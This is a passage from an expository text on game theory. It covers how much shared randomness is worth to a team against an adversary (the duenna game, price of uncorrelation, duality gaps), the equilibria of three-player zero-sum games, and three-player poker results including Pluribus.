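The middle term is a sum with one part for each lover, and only the αβ term involves both. Without the αβ term, the payoff is linear in the pair (α, β), so the minimax theorem applies to the simplified game. If the lovers could improve their guaranteed payoff in the simplified game, a small enough step in the same direction would also improve it in the real one, because the αβ term shrinks faster than the other terms. But they started from their best independent strategies, so they can't improve it in either game.

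Independent lovers can make αβ positive only by favouring the same place. The duenna then goes there, which lowers their chance of meeting by more than αβ raises it. With a shared coin, α and β are both 1/2 or both −1/2, with equal probability. The sum α + β is then zero on average, so neither place is better for the duenna, while αβ is always 1/4. By the same formulas, the lovers meet with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

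The product term also makes W nonconvex in (p, q), although W is convex in the joint distribution. W is 1 at (0, 0) and 3/4 at (1/2, 1/2), but at the midpoint (1/4, 1/4) it is 15/16, above their average of 7/8. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that such a function is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of the squared length of the strategy vector makes it convex. In the duenna game, adding (p² + q²)/2 is enough, because the result is the larger of 1 + (p − q)²/2 and p + q + (p − q)²/2, both of which are convex.

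### A team as one player who forgets

Two opponents with the same aim cannot always act as one player, because a common aim does not give them common random draws. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, agree that a team amounts to a single "virtual" player if it is perfectly coordinated. The lovers both want to meet, and they can agree in advance that each will toss a fair coin, but the two coins will disagree half the time.

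Whether opponents can correlate their play by talking in advance depends on what they can settle in secret. Iimura concludes that teammates who can communicate before play but not during it cannot correlate. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they can, because they may draw a joint plan at random before the game starts and then follow it. This is right if the target does not learn which plan they drew. Iimura's conclusion holds if the teammates can settle only their probabilities in advance, or if the target finds out everything they settle.

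Carminati and colleagues also describe a single player who resembles an uncoordinated team. This player, a coordinator, makes every member's decisions but, at each one, knows only what that member knows. In the duenna game, the coordinator chooses a destination for the first lover, forgets it, and then chooses one for the second. Game theorists call this forgetting imperfect recall.

A player using a mixed strategy randomly draws a complete plan before the game and follows it, while a player using a behavioural strategy makes a separate random draw at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved that the two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, who never forgets an observation or an action, because such a player can always take earlier draws into account when making the next one. The coordinator cannot do this, so tossing a new coin for each lover produces only independent strategies, whereas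 drawing a plan for both lovers in advance can produce the shared coin. The team's correlated strategies are thus the coordinator's mixed strategies, and its independent strategies are the coordinator's behavioural ones. Carminati and colleagues note that the set of behavioural strategies need not be convex, so the minimax theorem does not apply to it.

The correspondence also works in the other direction. Any two-player zero-sum game with imperfect recall becomes a team game if a different teammate makes the decision in each situation that the forgetful player can distinguish. (This excludes games in which a player loses count of how many moves there have been.)

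The same gap appears in one of their examples with successive moves. Chance picks 0 or 1 and shows it to player 1, who then publicly announces 0 or 1. Player 2, on the same team, and player 3, the target, both guess what chance picked, and the team wins only if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong. If the teammates randomise independently, any announcement that helps player 2 helps player 3 equally, and the team wins with probability 1/4. If they secretly toss a coin beforehand, player 1 can use it to decide whether to announce the true number or the other one. Player 2 then always guesses correctly, player 3 learns nothing, and the team wins half the time. A coordinator playing for both teammates would know chance's pick when making player 1's announcement but would have to forget it before making player 2's guess.

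### When the two values are equal

The threat value equals the maxmin value exactly when at least one optimal correlated strategy for the opponents is a product of individual distributions. If such a strategy exists, the opponents can play it independently and hold the target to the correlated threat value, which equals the maxmin value. Conversely, if the two values are equal, the opponents' best independent strategies hold the target to the correlated threat value, so their product is an optimal correlated strategy.

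With one opponent, every distribution over the opponent's actions is a mixed strategy, so taking the convex hull adds nothing. The same is true with several opponents if only one of them can affect the target's payoff.

**At most one opponent randomises.** Suppose that in some optimal correlated strategy every opponent except one plays a fixed action. If opponent 2 always plays j and opponent 3 plays k with probability y(k), the combination (j, k) has probability 1 × y(k), the product of their separate probabilities. The opponents can therefore play this strategy independently, without a shared coin.

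For example, suppose the duenna game is changed so that the first lover can also wait at a crossroads, from which he can always join the second. If he waits there and the second lover chooses a destination by tossing a coin, the duenna wins only if she picks the same destination. The lovers can therefore hold her to 1/2, which she can also guarantee by tossing a fair coin. In the classification by Hansen and colleagues, all the games without a gap are of this kind.

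This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the target plays matching pennies against two opponents at once, with a separate coin for each, and adds up the winnings. Both opponents must then toss fair coins to hold the target to 0, but they do not need to coordinate.

**Separable payoffs.** The target's payoff is separable if it is a sum of terms that each involve only one opponent. With two opponents,

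u(a₁, a₂, a₃) = f(a₁, a₂) + g(a₁, a₃).

Let the opponents play any correlated strategy c, and let c₂(a₂) and c₃(a₃) be the overall probabilities with which opponent 2 plays a₂ and opponent 3 plays a₃. The target's expected payoff from a₁ is

Σ c(a₂, a₃) [f(a₁, a₂) + g(a₁, a₃)] = Σ c₂(a₂) f(a₁, a₂) + Σ c₃(a₃) g(a₁, a₃),

where the first sum runs over all combinations and the other two over single actions. To get the first term on the right, add up c(a₂, a₃) over a₃, on which f does not depend. The second term works the same way. The right-hand side contains only individual probabilities, so opponents who draw independently from c₂ and c₃ give the target the same payoff from every action as c does. Any optimal correlated strategy can be replaced in this way, and the threat value therefore equals the maxmin value. The argument is the same for any number of opponents. Games on networks, in which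 each pair of neighbours plays its own two-player game, have payoffs of this kind.

The same simplification is useful in two-player games with very large sets of actions. In one example from *Solving Combinatorial Games using Products, Projections and Lexicographically Optimal Bases* (2016), each player picks a spanning tree of a network, meaning a set of links that joins all the points without forming a loop. One player wants the two trees to share few links and the other wants many. The expected number of shared links depends only on how often each player uses each link, even though the links in a tree cannot be chosen independently.

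When payoffs are not separable, individual probabilities can be a poor guide to a team's payoff. Schulman and Vazirani found that one cannot bound the gap by replacing a team's correlated strategy with independent draws that have the same individual probabilities, so they had to construct the independent strategies differently.

Payoffs are separable if, for each action of the target, a change in one opponent's action changes the target's payoff by the same amount whatever the other opponents do. The payoffs in the duenna game are not separable. If the duenna is at the bridge and the first lover moves from the bridge to the cottage, her payoff stays the same if the second lover is at the bridge but falls by 1 if the second lover is at the cottage.

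If she instead earned 1/2 for each lover she finds, her payoff would be separable. She would expect (p + q)/2 at the bridge and 1 − (p + q)/2 at the cottage, so the lovers could hold her to 1/2 whenever p + q = 1. They could do this by flipping separate coins, flipping a shared coin, or always going to different places. Her maxmin value would also be 1/2.

The duenna's actual payoff is this separable payoff plus 1/2 whenever the lovers are in different places. Hargreaves Heap and Seven call two games strategically equivalent if they differ only by a term like this, which depends on the other players' actions but not on the player's own. The duenna has the same best replies in both games because she cannot affect whether the lovers are together. The extra term averages 1/4 when the lovers toss separate coins and 0 when they share one, which accounts for the whole gap between 3/4 and 1/2.

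## How much coordination is worth to a team

Most work on how much coordination is worth concerns team games, in which several players receive the same payoff and one adversary receives its negative. The adversary is the target and the teammates are the opponents, so the adversary's threat value is the negative of the payoff the teammates can guarantee by randomizing independently. In the duenna game, the lovers can guarantee 1/4 by tossing separate coins and 1/2 by sharing one. In other games, a shared coin can multiply the guaranteed payoff by thousands or add almost nothing.

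### The team's best equilibrium

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teammates who must randomise separately. Team-maxmin strategies, one for each teammate, give the team the highest payoff it can guarantee against the target under this restriction. A team-maxmin equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the teammates play such strategies. They showed that any set of team-maxmin strategies is part of an equilibrium, and that the team-maxmin equilibria are exactly the equilibria that give the team its highest payoff.

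The second result has a short proof, which Iimura repeats. No equilibrium pays the target less than the threat value, so none pays the team more than the team-maxmin payoff. In an equilibrium that reaches this maximum, the target replies optimally, so the team's strategies guarantee that payoff and the equilibrium is a team-maxmin equilibrium. When the opponents are a team, the target's lowest equilibrium payoff equals the threat value.

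The first result follows from the weaker form of the minimax theorem, in which only one opponent at a time may deviate. That theorem gives the target a strategy against which no teammate gains by deviating alone. In the duenna game, the duenna follows this strategy by tossing a fair coin. If she instead went to the bridge with probability 0.6, she would still be playing a best reply to the lovers' coin tosses, but either lover would do better by always going to the cottage.

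In the duenna game's two other equilibria, the lovers never meet. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) uses an equivalent game to show that the ratio between a team's best and worst equilibrium payoffs has no upper limit. Teammates can avoid the bad equilibria without shared randomness by agreeing on their probabilities in advance. This raises the lovers' payoff from 0 to 1/4, but they need a shared coin to reach 1/2.

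### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico and colleagues define the price of uncorrelation as the payoff a team can guarantee with correlated strategies, divided by the payoff it can guarantee with independent ones. This ratio is 2 in the duenna game. To find out how large it can get, they use a game with n players, made up of n − 1 teammates and the target, each with m actions. The team gets 1 if all n players choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. With three players and two actions, this is the duenna game with the duenna's two actions swapped.

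Correlated teammates can pick one of the m actions at random and all play it, so they match the target with probability 1/m whatever the target does. They cannot do better, because if the target also picks at random, any combination of the teammates' actions matches the target's with probability at most 1/m.

For independent teammates, let π(a) be the probability that all of them play action a, which is the product of their individual probabilities for a. The target plays the action with the smallest π. Multiplying π(a) over all m actions gives the same result as multiplying together every teammate's m probabilities. A teammate's probabilities add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/m, and it is then (1/m)^m. The product of all the π(a) is therefore at most (1/m)^(m(n−1)), and the smallest of these m numbers is at most (1/m)^(n−1). Teammates who all randomise evenly reach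 this bound. The ratio of 1/m to 1/m^(n−1) is m^(n−2):

| Players, including the target | Actions each | Correlated payoff | Independent payoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/32 | 16 |
| 6 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/100,000 | 10,000 |

No game with payoffs between 0 and 1 has a higher ratio. The proof replaces any correlated strategy with independent ones. One teammate plays each action as often as under the correlated strategy, and each of the others randomises evenly over the actions they sometimes play under it. If the correlated strategy plays a combination of actions with probability c, the first teammate plays their part of it with probability at least c, and each of the other n − 2 teammates plays theirs with probability at least 1/m. The combination therefore still has probability at least c/m^(n−2). Since no payoff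 is negative, the team keeps at least 1/m^(n−2) of its payoff against every reply.

### Ordinary games are far from the worst case

The worst case arises only in games where the team gets nothing if a single teammate fails to coordinate. To see what happens in other games, Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games of each size with random payoffs between 0 and 1. The games had three players with up to 150 actions each, four with up to 50, or five with up to 30. The researchers computed the correlated payoff exactly and used an optimisation program to approximate the independent payoff from below, so their ratios are at least as high as the true ones.

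In three-player games, the average ratio levelled off at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. The worst case for 150 actions is 150. The average ratio rose with the number of players but stayed close to 1 even with five.

Random payoffs make a result like this almost inevitable. In a three-player game with 150 actions each and payoffs drawn evenly between 0 and 1, two teammates who randomise evenly get the average of 22,500 payoffs against each of the target's actions, which is very close to 1/2. If the target randomises evenly, each of the team's 22,500 combinations of actions earns the average of 150 payoffs, and the best combination earns about 0.6. The ratio therefore cannot be much above 1.2, however well the teammates coordinate. The experiment shows that a team seldom needs shared randomness when its payoffs have no pattern, but it is weak evidence about games in which the teammates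 have to match. Most of the structured games in the experiment behaved like the random ones. The exception was a model of firms competing on price, where correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

However, structure does not always make correlation valuable. In *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, Orzech and Rinard (2023) study k agents who each choose a route through a road network, while interceptors add a cost α to the road segments they select. In one version of the game, the team pays for a route once, however many agents take it, so the agents want to travel together without being predictable. With m separate routes of equal length, one interceptor, and a basic cost of 1 per route, agents with shared randomness all take the same random route and pay 1 + α/m on average. With separate randomness, they spread over an expected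 m(1 − (1 − 1/m)^k) routes, and the average cost is higher by the same factor.

With ten routes and four agents, this factor is about 3.4, whereas the ratio is 1,000 for four teammates with ten actions each in the matching game. In general, Orzech and Rinard find that the ratio grows no faster than either the number of agents or the number of segments that would have to close to cut the origin off from the destination. They attribute the difference to interceptors being able to slow the agents down but not stop them.

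The formula applies only if α is large enough to make randomising worthwhile. Two agents with two routes lose 1.5 + 0.75α on average if they toss separate coins, and 1 + α if both always take the same route. The fixed route is better whenever α is below 2, and the price of uncorrelation is then even smaller.

### Measuring the loss as a difference

A ratio depends on where the payoff scale starts. If the lovers got 2 for meeting and 1 for failing to meet, they could guarantee 3/2 with a shared coin and 5/4 without one, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.2 although the game would be strategically the same. A large ratio can also come from two small numbers. With six players and ten actions, correlation multiplies the team's payoff in the matching game by 10,000, but raises it by less than a tenth of the difference between the best and worst payoffs.

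Schulman and Vazirani measure the loss as a difference instead, with payoffs between −1 and 1. For a single target who faces k opponents with m actions each, their result is

threat value − maxmin value ≤ (1 − maxmin value)(1 − m^(1−k)).

In the duenna game, if the duenna gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, her maxmin value changes from 1/2 to 0 and her threat value from 3/4 to 1/2. With k = 2 and m = 2, the right-hand side is (1 − 0)(1 − 1/2) = 1/2, so the game reaches the bound.

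The proof starts from the opponents' best correlated strategy, c, and replaces it with independent strategies that give every combination of actions at least γ times its probability under c. The target's payoff is then a weighted average, with weight γ on the payoff under c, which is at most the maxmin value, and weight 1 − γ on a payoff of at most 1. The target therefore gets at most γ × maxmin value + (1 − γ), which exceeds the maxmin value by (1 − γ)(1 − maxmin value). The proof needs γ to be m^(1−k).

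Making c independent by having each opponent draw separately, with the same individual probabilities as under c, fails when c includes a rare combination. Suppose that under c two opponents both play A with probability 0.99 and both play B with probability 0.01. If they draw separately, both play B with probability only 0.0001, a hundredth of what it was. The rarer the combination, the smaller the fraction of its probability that remains, so no fixed γ works for every correlated strategy.

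The remedy is for each opponent to play rare actions more often than c does. If an opponent plays an action with probability p under c, Schulman and Vazirani raise it to at least

(1/m) × (mp)^(1/k).

With two opponents and two actions, each opponent plays an action with probability at least √(p/2), where p is the original probability that both play it. This minimum is about 0.07 for B and 0.70 for A. The minimums never add up to more than 1, because an average of k-th roots is at most the k-th root of the average. Any leftover probability can go to any action. The opponents now both play B with probability at least 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.005, which is half the original 0.01. They both play A with probability at least 0.495, half the original 0.99.

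The same argument works for any k and m. Multiplying the k minimum probabilities for a combination gives m^(1−k) times the product of the k-th roots of the individual probabilities. Each individual probability is at least the probability of the whole combination under c, so the product of their k-th roots is also at least that probability, which gives γ = m^(1−k).

The method of Basilico and colleagues keeps the same share. In the example, one opponent would play B with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 1/2, which again gives 0.005. With k = n − 1, the share m^(1−k) is the reciprocal of their worst-case ratio, and the two bounds are the same inequality on different payoff scales. If the target's payoff is u, between −1 and 1, and the team's is (1 − u)/2, between 0 and 1, both bounds mean that independent teammates can always secure at least m^(1−k) of what correlated teammates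 can.

A variant of the duenna game shows how large the difference can be with only two lovers. Let there be m meeting places, of which the duenna can watch one. Lovers with a shared secret can pick a place at random and meet with probability 1 − 1/m. Independent lovers can guarantee only 1/4, however many places there are. For each place, let s be the square root of the probability that both lovers go there. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the values of s add up to at most 1. The duenna watches the place with the largest value, S, so the lovers meet with probability equal to the sum of the squares of the other values. None of these values exceeds S and together they add up to at most 1 − S, so the sum of their squares is at most S(1 − S), which is never more than 1/4. The lovers reach 1/4 by each tossing a fair coin to choose between the same two places. With ten places, they meet with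 probability 0.9 if they share a secret and 0.25 if they do not. Extra places don't help independent lovers, because spreading out makes them more likely to miss each other.

### Two teams

Schulman and Vazirani developed their measure for games between two teams, each of which may lack shared randomness. Their examples include competing firms and competing species. In the species example, the players on a team are genes whose variants occur independently of one another. In games between two such teams, the team that commits last has an advantage, which they call the duality gap. It equals the sum of what each team loses by being unable to correlate.

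For two teams of k players with two actions each, the largest possible gap between a team's payoffs from committing second and committing first is 2(1 − 2^(1−k)), on a scale from −1 to 1. The game that reaches this gap rewards unanimity. If only one team is unanimous, that team wins. If both are, they play matching pennies with their common choices, and if neither is, the game is a tie. If the first team commits to independent strategies, one of its two unanimous choices has probability at most 2^(−k), and the second team can reply with the unanimous choice that loses only to that one. The gap is 1 for teams of two and 1.875 for teams of five, so for larger teams the result depends almost entirely on which team commits first.

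In the same game, if two members of one team have to commit before anyone on the other team, their team can expect −1/2 or worse, however many members have yet to choose. Schulman and Vazirani also construct a game in which swapping two consecutive players in the order changes the value by an amount proportional to 1/k, although the gap between the two extreme orders does not vanish.

### Games with several moves

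In a game with one simultaneous move, teammates can either share a random draw or not. Card games such as bridge give them more possibilities, because each player learns things during play that their partner does not know. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguish three degrees of coordination:

- **No coordination.** Teammates make all their random draws separately, and the best they can do is a team-maxmin equilibrium.
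- **A plan agreed before play.** Teammates draw a joint plan in secret before the game, then act on it without further private contact.
- **Communication during play.** Teammates can also tell each other privately what they see as the game goes on.

Farina describes the second case with envelopes. The team meets in secret, writes several plans that tell each member what to do in every situation, and seals each plan in an envelope. Just before the game, it picks one envelope at random. This case fits bridge, and also poker players who collude but cannot signal at the table. Teammates who can communicate during play are in effect a single player. More coordination never lowers the team's payoff, because the team can still do everything it could do with less.

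Celli and Gatti separate the three cases with a game that includes a spy. The target first chooses one of m actions. The spy, who is on the team, sees the choice but has no actions. The remaining n − 2 teammates then choose without seeing anything, and the team gets 1 if they all match the target and 0 otherwise.

| | Team's payoff | With m = 2 and n = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | (1/m)^(n−2) | 1/16 |
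| A plan agreed before play | 1/m | 1/2 |
| Communication during play | 1 | 1 |

The plan ensures that the four teammates agree with one another, but they can learn what the target chose only from the spy's report. If the spy has only one teammate, the plan is worth nothing, because that teammate has nobody else to coordinate with.

Games of different shapes can be compared by L, the number of ways a game can end. Celli and Gatti construct games in which communication during play is worth L/2 times as much to a team as no coordination, and √L times as much as a plan agreed before play. In others, such a plan is worth L/4 times as much as no coordination. All three ratios grow without limit as L increases.

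The ratios they measured on random games were much lower than the worst case. They generated three-player games of up to 15 moves with two actions at each decision, drew the payoffs uniformly between 0 and 1, and varied how much information the players lacked. In games with 2,048 possible endings, the worst-case ratio of communication to a plan is more than 45, but the measured average was below 2. The ratios hardly grew with the size of the game and were highest when players knew least about earlier moves. If every player sees every move, all three ratios are 1. As with the random tables, nothing in these games makes the team's payoff depend on agreement, so the averages are a better guide to games with random payoffs than to bridge.

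A secret plan can sometimes help a team as much as a private channel. In the guessing game from Carminati and colleagues, such a plan turns player 1's public announcement into a code that only player 2 can read, and the team wins half the time. A private channel would not help more, because a target who knows nothing still guesses correctly half the time. The spy game has no public move that could carry a code.

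In large games between two teams, a strategy that is safe against each opponent separately may not be safe against them together. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two players on each side, who each choose 0 or 1. All four playing 0 is a Nash equilibrium in which team 1 gets 1. If either member of team 1 switches alone, the team's payoff falls to 0 or −1, but if both switch together, it rises to 2.

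A correlated equilibrium between the teams would rule this out, but it must be checked against every joint strategy, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the team. Liu and colleagues check only a sample. Their algorithm lets teammates choose in sequence, each knowing the earlier choices, and controls how many joint changes it tests as the game grows. In several large games, including a simulated football match, opposing teams gained less by changing strategy against this algorithm than against the best earlier method.

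### When teammates' interests only partly agree

All these results assume that teammates want the same thing. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, drops the assumption. In the main example, the target has one action that is always best, so only the two teammates' choices matter. Each either dares or backs down:

| | Player 2: back down | Player 2: dare |
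|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: back down** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1: dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the analyst treats the two players as a team and gives each the average of their payoffs, backing down is better whatever the other does, so the plan is for both to back down, for a total of 12. But each player would rather dare if the other backs down, so neither has a reason to keep to the plan. If one deviates, the total is 9, and if both do, it is 0.

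Zhang's alternative is a co-opetition equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of actions and tells each teammate only their own part. The target's strategy must be a best reply to the distribution, and no teammate may gain by disobeying. In the example, the mediator tells both players to back down with probability 1/2, only player 1 to dare with probability 1/4, and only player 2 to dare with probability 1/4. A player told to dare knows that the other will back down, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. A player told to back down believes that the other was told the same with probability 2/3. Backing down then gives (2/3)(6) + (1/3)(2) = 14/3, and daring gives (2/3)(7) + (1/3)(0) = 14/3, so the player gains nothing by disobeying. The players' average total is 10.5, compared with 28/3 (about 9.3) in the best Nash equilibrium.

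Each player's recommendation must stay secret from teammates as well as from the target. If both players knew the mediator had told them both to back down, each would dare. But lovers with identical payoffs can safely show each other the coin, because neither would want to use it against the other.

Zhang calls the loss from assuming identical interests the price of ignoring heterogeneity and proves that it can be arbitrarily large. In the example it is 10.5, the team's entire payoff, but only because the definition assumes that both players deviate from the naive plan. If only one did, the loss would be 1.5. If the players could make a binding commitment to the naive plan, they would get 12, more than in any co-opetition equilibrium. The price therefore depends on whether the team can enforce its plans as well as on how much its members' interests differ.

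## What equilibrium play does not guarantee with three or more players

A hostile team can hold a player below their payoff in every Nash equilibrium, but a player can also do worse than expected without any hostility or collusion. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, and the player's equilibrium strategy secures at least that payoff against any opponent. The players do not have to agree on an equilibrium, and a linear program can find one. With three players, each of these guarantees can fail.

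### A coin that changes hands

Suppose three players sit at a table and only player 2 has a choice to make. Player 2 must either pass a coin from player 1 to player 3 or pass one from player 3 to player 1:

| Player 2's choice | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin goes from 1 to 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin goes from 3 to 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The payoffs in each row add up to zero. Player 2 gets 0 either way, and the other players have no choices to make, so any strategy of player 2, pure or mixed, gives a Nash equilibrium. If player 2 sends the coin to player 1 with probability s, player 1's expected payoff is 2s − 1, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Player 1 can secure only −1, the worst payoff in the game.

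Player 1's threat value is also −1, because only one opponent affects the outcome. The problem therefore comes from indifference, not shared randomness. A player who randomises in an equilibrium earns the same from every action they use. In a two-player zero-sum game, the other player's payoff is the negative of this amount, so it is also the same for each of those actions. In a three-player zero-sum game, player 2's indifference fixes only the sum of the other two payoffs, and player 2's choice can change how that sum is divided.

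Breaking the exact tie does not protect player 1. Suppose player 2 earned a hundredth of a coin, at player 3's expense, for sending the coin to player 1. The game would then have a single equilibrium, in which player 1 gains a coin. Player 1 could still guarantee only −1, and a mistake that cost player 2 a hundredth of a coin would cost player 1 two coins. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes can never hurt a player who keeps to an equilibrium strategy.

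### The dummy player

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in their 1944 book how to turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. They add a fictitious player who has no choices and receives the negative of the other two players' total payoff. The original players' payoffs do not change, so the equilibria stay the same.

In the film game from the first section, one spouse gets 2 and the other gets 1 if they attend the same film, and both get nothing if they do not. Adding a dummy player who loses 3 whenever they meet makes the game zero-sum, but its equilibria still pay the wife 2, 1 or 2/3. If she plays her part of the equilibrium she prefers and her husband plays his part of the one he prefers, they attend different films and both get 0, although each could have secured 2/3.

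The zero-sum condition is much weaker with three players than with two. Two players whose payoffs add up to zero have no common interest, but with three players, any two may both gain at the expense of the third. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one of an arbitrary two-player game, because adding a dummy third player can make any two-player game zero-sum.

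### The three equilibria of the duenna game

The duenna game has exactly three equilibria. In one, all three players toss fair coins, and the lovers meet alone with probability 1/4. In the other two, all three players go to the same place, so the lovers never meet alone. Gossner and Hörner mistakenly call the first equilibrium unique.

Suppose the duenna always goes to the bridge. The lovers can then meet only at the cottage, so each strictly prefers the cottage if there is any chance that the other will be there. Therefore either both are certain to go to the cottage or both are certain to go to the bridge. In the first case the duenna would rather go to the cottage too, so only the second is an equilibrium. By the same argument with the places swapped, all three going to the cottage is also an equilibrium.

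Now suppose the duenna goes to the bridge with a probability r strictly between 0 and 1. She must be indifferent between the bridge and the cottage, which requires p + q = 1, where p and q are the lovers' probabilities of going to the bridge. The lovers cannot be certain to go to different places, because either could then join the other and sometimes escape her. Since p + q = 1, both must therefore randomise, and each must be indifferent. The first lover meets the second without the duenna with probability (1 − r)q at the bridge and r(1 − q) at the cottage, and these are equal only if q = r. By the same reasoning p = r, so all three probabilities are 1/2.

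The mistake by Gossner and Hörner does not affect the threat value of 3/4, which depends only on what the lovers can do against a duenna who replies optimally, but it matters for predicting play. The two equilibria in which the lovers never meet can survive small errors. Suppose everyone intends to go to the bridge, but each lover strays to the cottage with probability 0.01 and the duenna strays there with probability 0.02. The bridge is still the better choice for each lover, because a lover who goes there meets the other with probability 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.0198, compared with 0.01 × 0.98, or 0.0098, at the cottage.

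If the lovers split a prize of 1 when they meet and the duenna keeps it when they don't, the three payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Going to the bridge is an equilibrium strategy for the duenna, but it guarantees her nothing. If she goes there while the lovers play their parts of the cottage equilibrium, they meet every time and she gets 0, even though all three players are using equilibrium strategies. Tossing a coin would have guaranteed her an expected payoff of 1/2. The coin toss is also an equilibrium strategy, but it does not guarantee the expected payoff of 3/4 that she gets in its equilibrium.

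### Poker with three players

The same failures appear in games that nobody designed to produce them. *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game* (Nash and Shapley, 1950) analyses a game in which each player pays a fixed ante into the pot and receives one card, High or Low with equal probability. The players then take turns to bet or pass. Once someone bets, the others must match the bet or fold and lose their ante. The best card among those who bet or match wins the pot, and equal cards split it. If nobody bets, the players take back their antes.

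Nash and Shapley say that a game has a value if each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Their game has a value if the ante is no larger than the bet. It also has one if the ante is more than four times the bet. Each player can then guarantee at least 0 by always betting, and since the three payoffs add up to 0, each must be 0 in every equilibrium.

When the ante is about 1.038 times the bet, the game has a continuous range of equilibria in which only player 2's behaviour varies. Player 2 loses an average of 0.0475 antes per hand in all of them, but player 1's average loss ranges from 0.0755 to 0.0826 antes and player 3's average gain from 0.1230 to 0.1301. Player 2 can therefore shift up to 0.0071 antes per hand from player 1 to player 3 without changing its own average loss.

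In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same payoffs and are interchangeable. In Nash and Shapley's three-player poker game, one property can hold without the other. When the ante is 1.038 times the bet, the equilibria are interchangeable because only one player's strategy varies, but their payoffs differ, so the game has no value. For slightly larger antes, up to about 1.126 times the bet, every equilibrium that Nash and Shapley found gives the same payoffs, but the equilibria are not interchangeable, because two players each control one of the varying probabilities and those probabilities must be compatible.

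Nash and Shapley also computed what each player can secure if the other two form a coalition, which is the player's maxmin value. The coalition's members can agree on a plan but do not see each other's cards. With the ante equal to the bet, the payoffs in antes per hand are:

| | Equilibrium payoff | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −0.0735 | −0.0833 |
| Player 2 | −0.0479 | −0.0568 |
| Player 3 | 0.1214 | 0.0156 |

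Player 3 would lose the most from collusion by the other two players, almost nine-tenths of its equilibrium profit. Players 1 and 3 can hold player 2 to its maxmin value only by correlating their play, choosing one joint plan with probability 8/11 and another with probability 3/11. The coalitions against player 1 and against player 3 can hold their targets to their maxmin values by randomising separately. Player 2 is therefore the only player whose threat value exceeds its maxmin value.

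Nash and Shapley's costless transfer appears only at particular ratios of ante to bet. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a costless transfer in a game with ordinary stakes. Kuhn poker is a very small version of poker that Harold Kuhn solved for two players. In the three-player version, each player antes one chip and receives one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. There is one round of betting, and each bet is one chip.

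Szafron and his co-authors studied the solutions that a learning algorithm reached from different random starts, worked out a formula that described them, and proved that every member of the resulting family is an equilibrium. Whether the game has other equilibria remains open. In this family player 1 always checks, which means passing without betting. Player 2 may then bluff by betting with one of the two lowest cards. The probability of a bluff with either card can be anything up to 1/4, subject to some further conditions, and player 2's own payoff does not depend on it. The other two payoffs do. The table gives average winnings in chips per 96 hands:

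| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, player 2 never bluffs | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Equilibrium, player 2 bluffs as often as possible | −3 | −2 | 5 |
| Strategies from different equilibria | −2 | −3 | 5 |

By bluffing, player 2 raises player 1's losses by half. Player 1 cannot do anything about this by switching to another equilibrium in the family, because they all prescribe essentially the same strategy for player 1.

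The last row combines strategies from different equilibria. Player 2 bluffs with card 1 but not with card 2, which is right if player 3 bets with card 1 half the time after two checks. But player 3 follows another equilibrium and never makes that bet. Player 2 then loses more than in any equilibrium of the family and would gain by changing strategy. Szafron and colleagues recommend that player 2 bluff equally often with both cards and that player 3 never bet with card 1 after two checks. These choices guarantee −2 for player 2 and 4 for player 3, but only if everyone plays some strategy from the family.

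In *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, Billingham (2017) found the same kind of transfer in a still smaller game when the pot is large enough, and three distinct equilibria in a simplified version of that game. Costless transfers occur in several small poker games, but these results do not show how large the transfers would be in full-size poker.

### Pluribus

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm described in 2019, was the first program to beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Carnegie Mellon University, where its developers worked, reported that it came out ahead over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, playing five at a time. Each of them had won more than a million dollars at poker.

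Pluribus learned its basic strategy through self-play, or playing against copies of itself. It began by acting at random. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much better each alternative action would have done, then chose the better actions more often. This took eight days on one server and cost an estimated $144. During matches, the program refined the strategy by searching ahead from its current position.

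In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy from this kind of learning converges to a Nash equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm write that with more players their methods "do not have known strong theoretical guarantees on performance". They also doubt that an equilibrium would be the right goal even if they could compute one. Their example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player separately computes an equilibrium and takes a position from it, the positions are unlikely to be evenly spaced.

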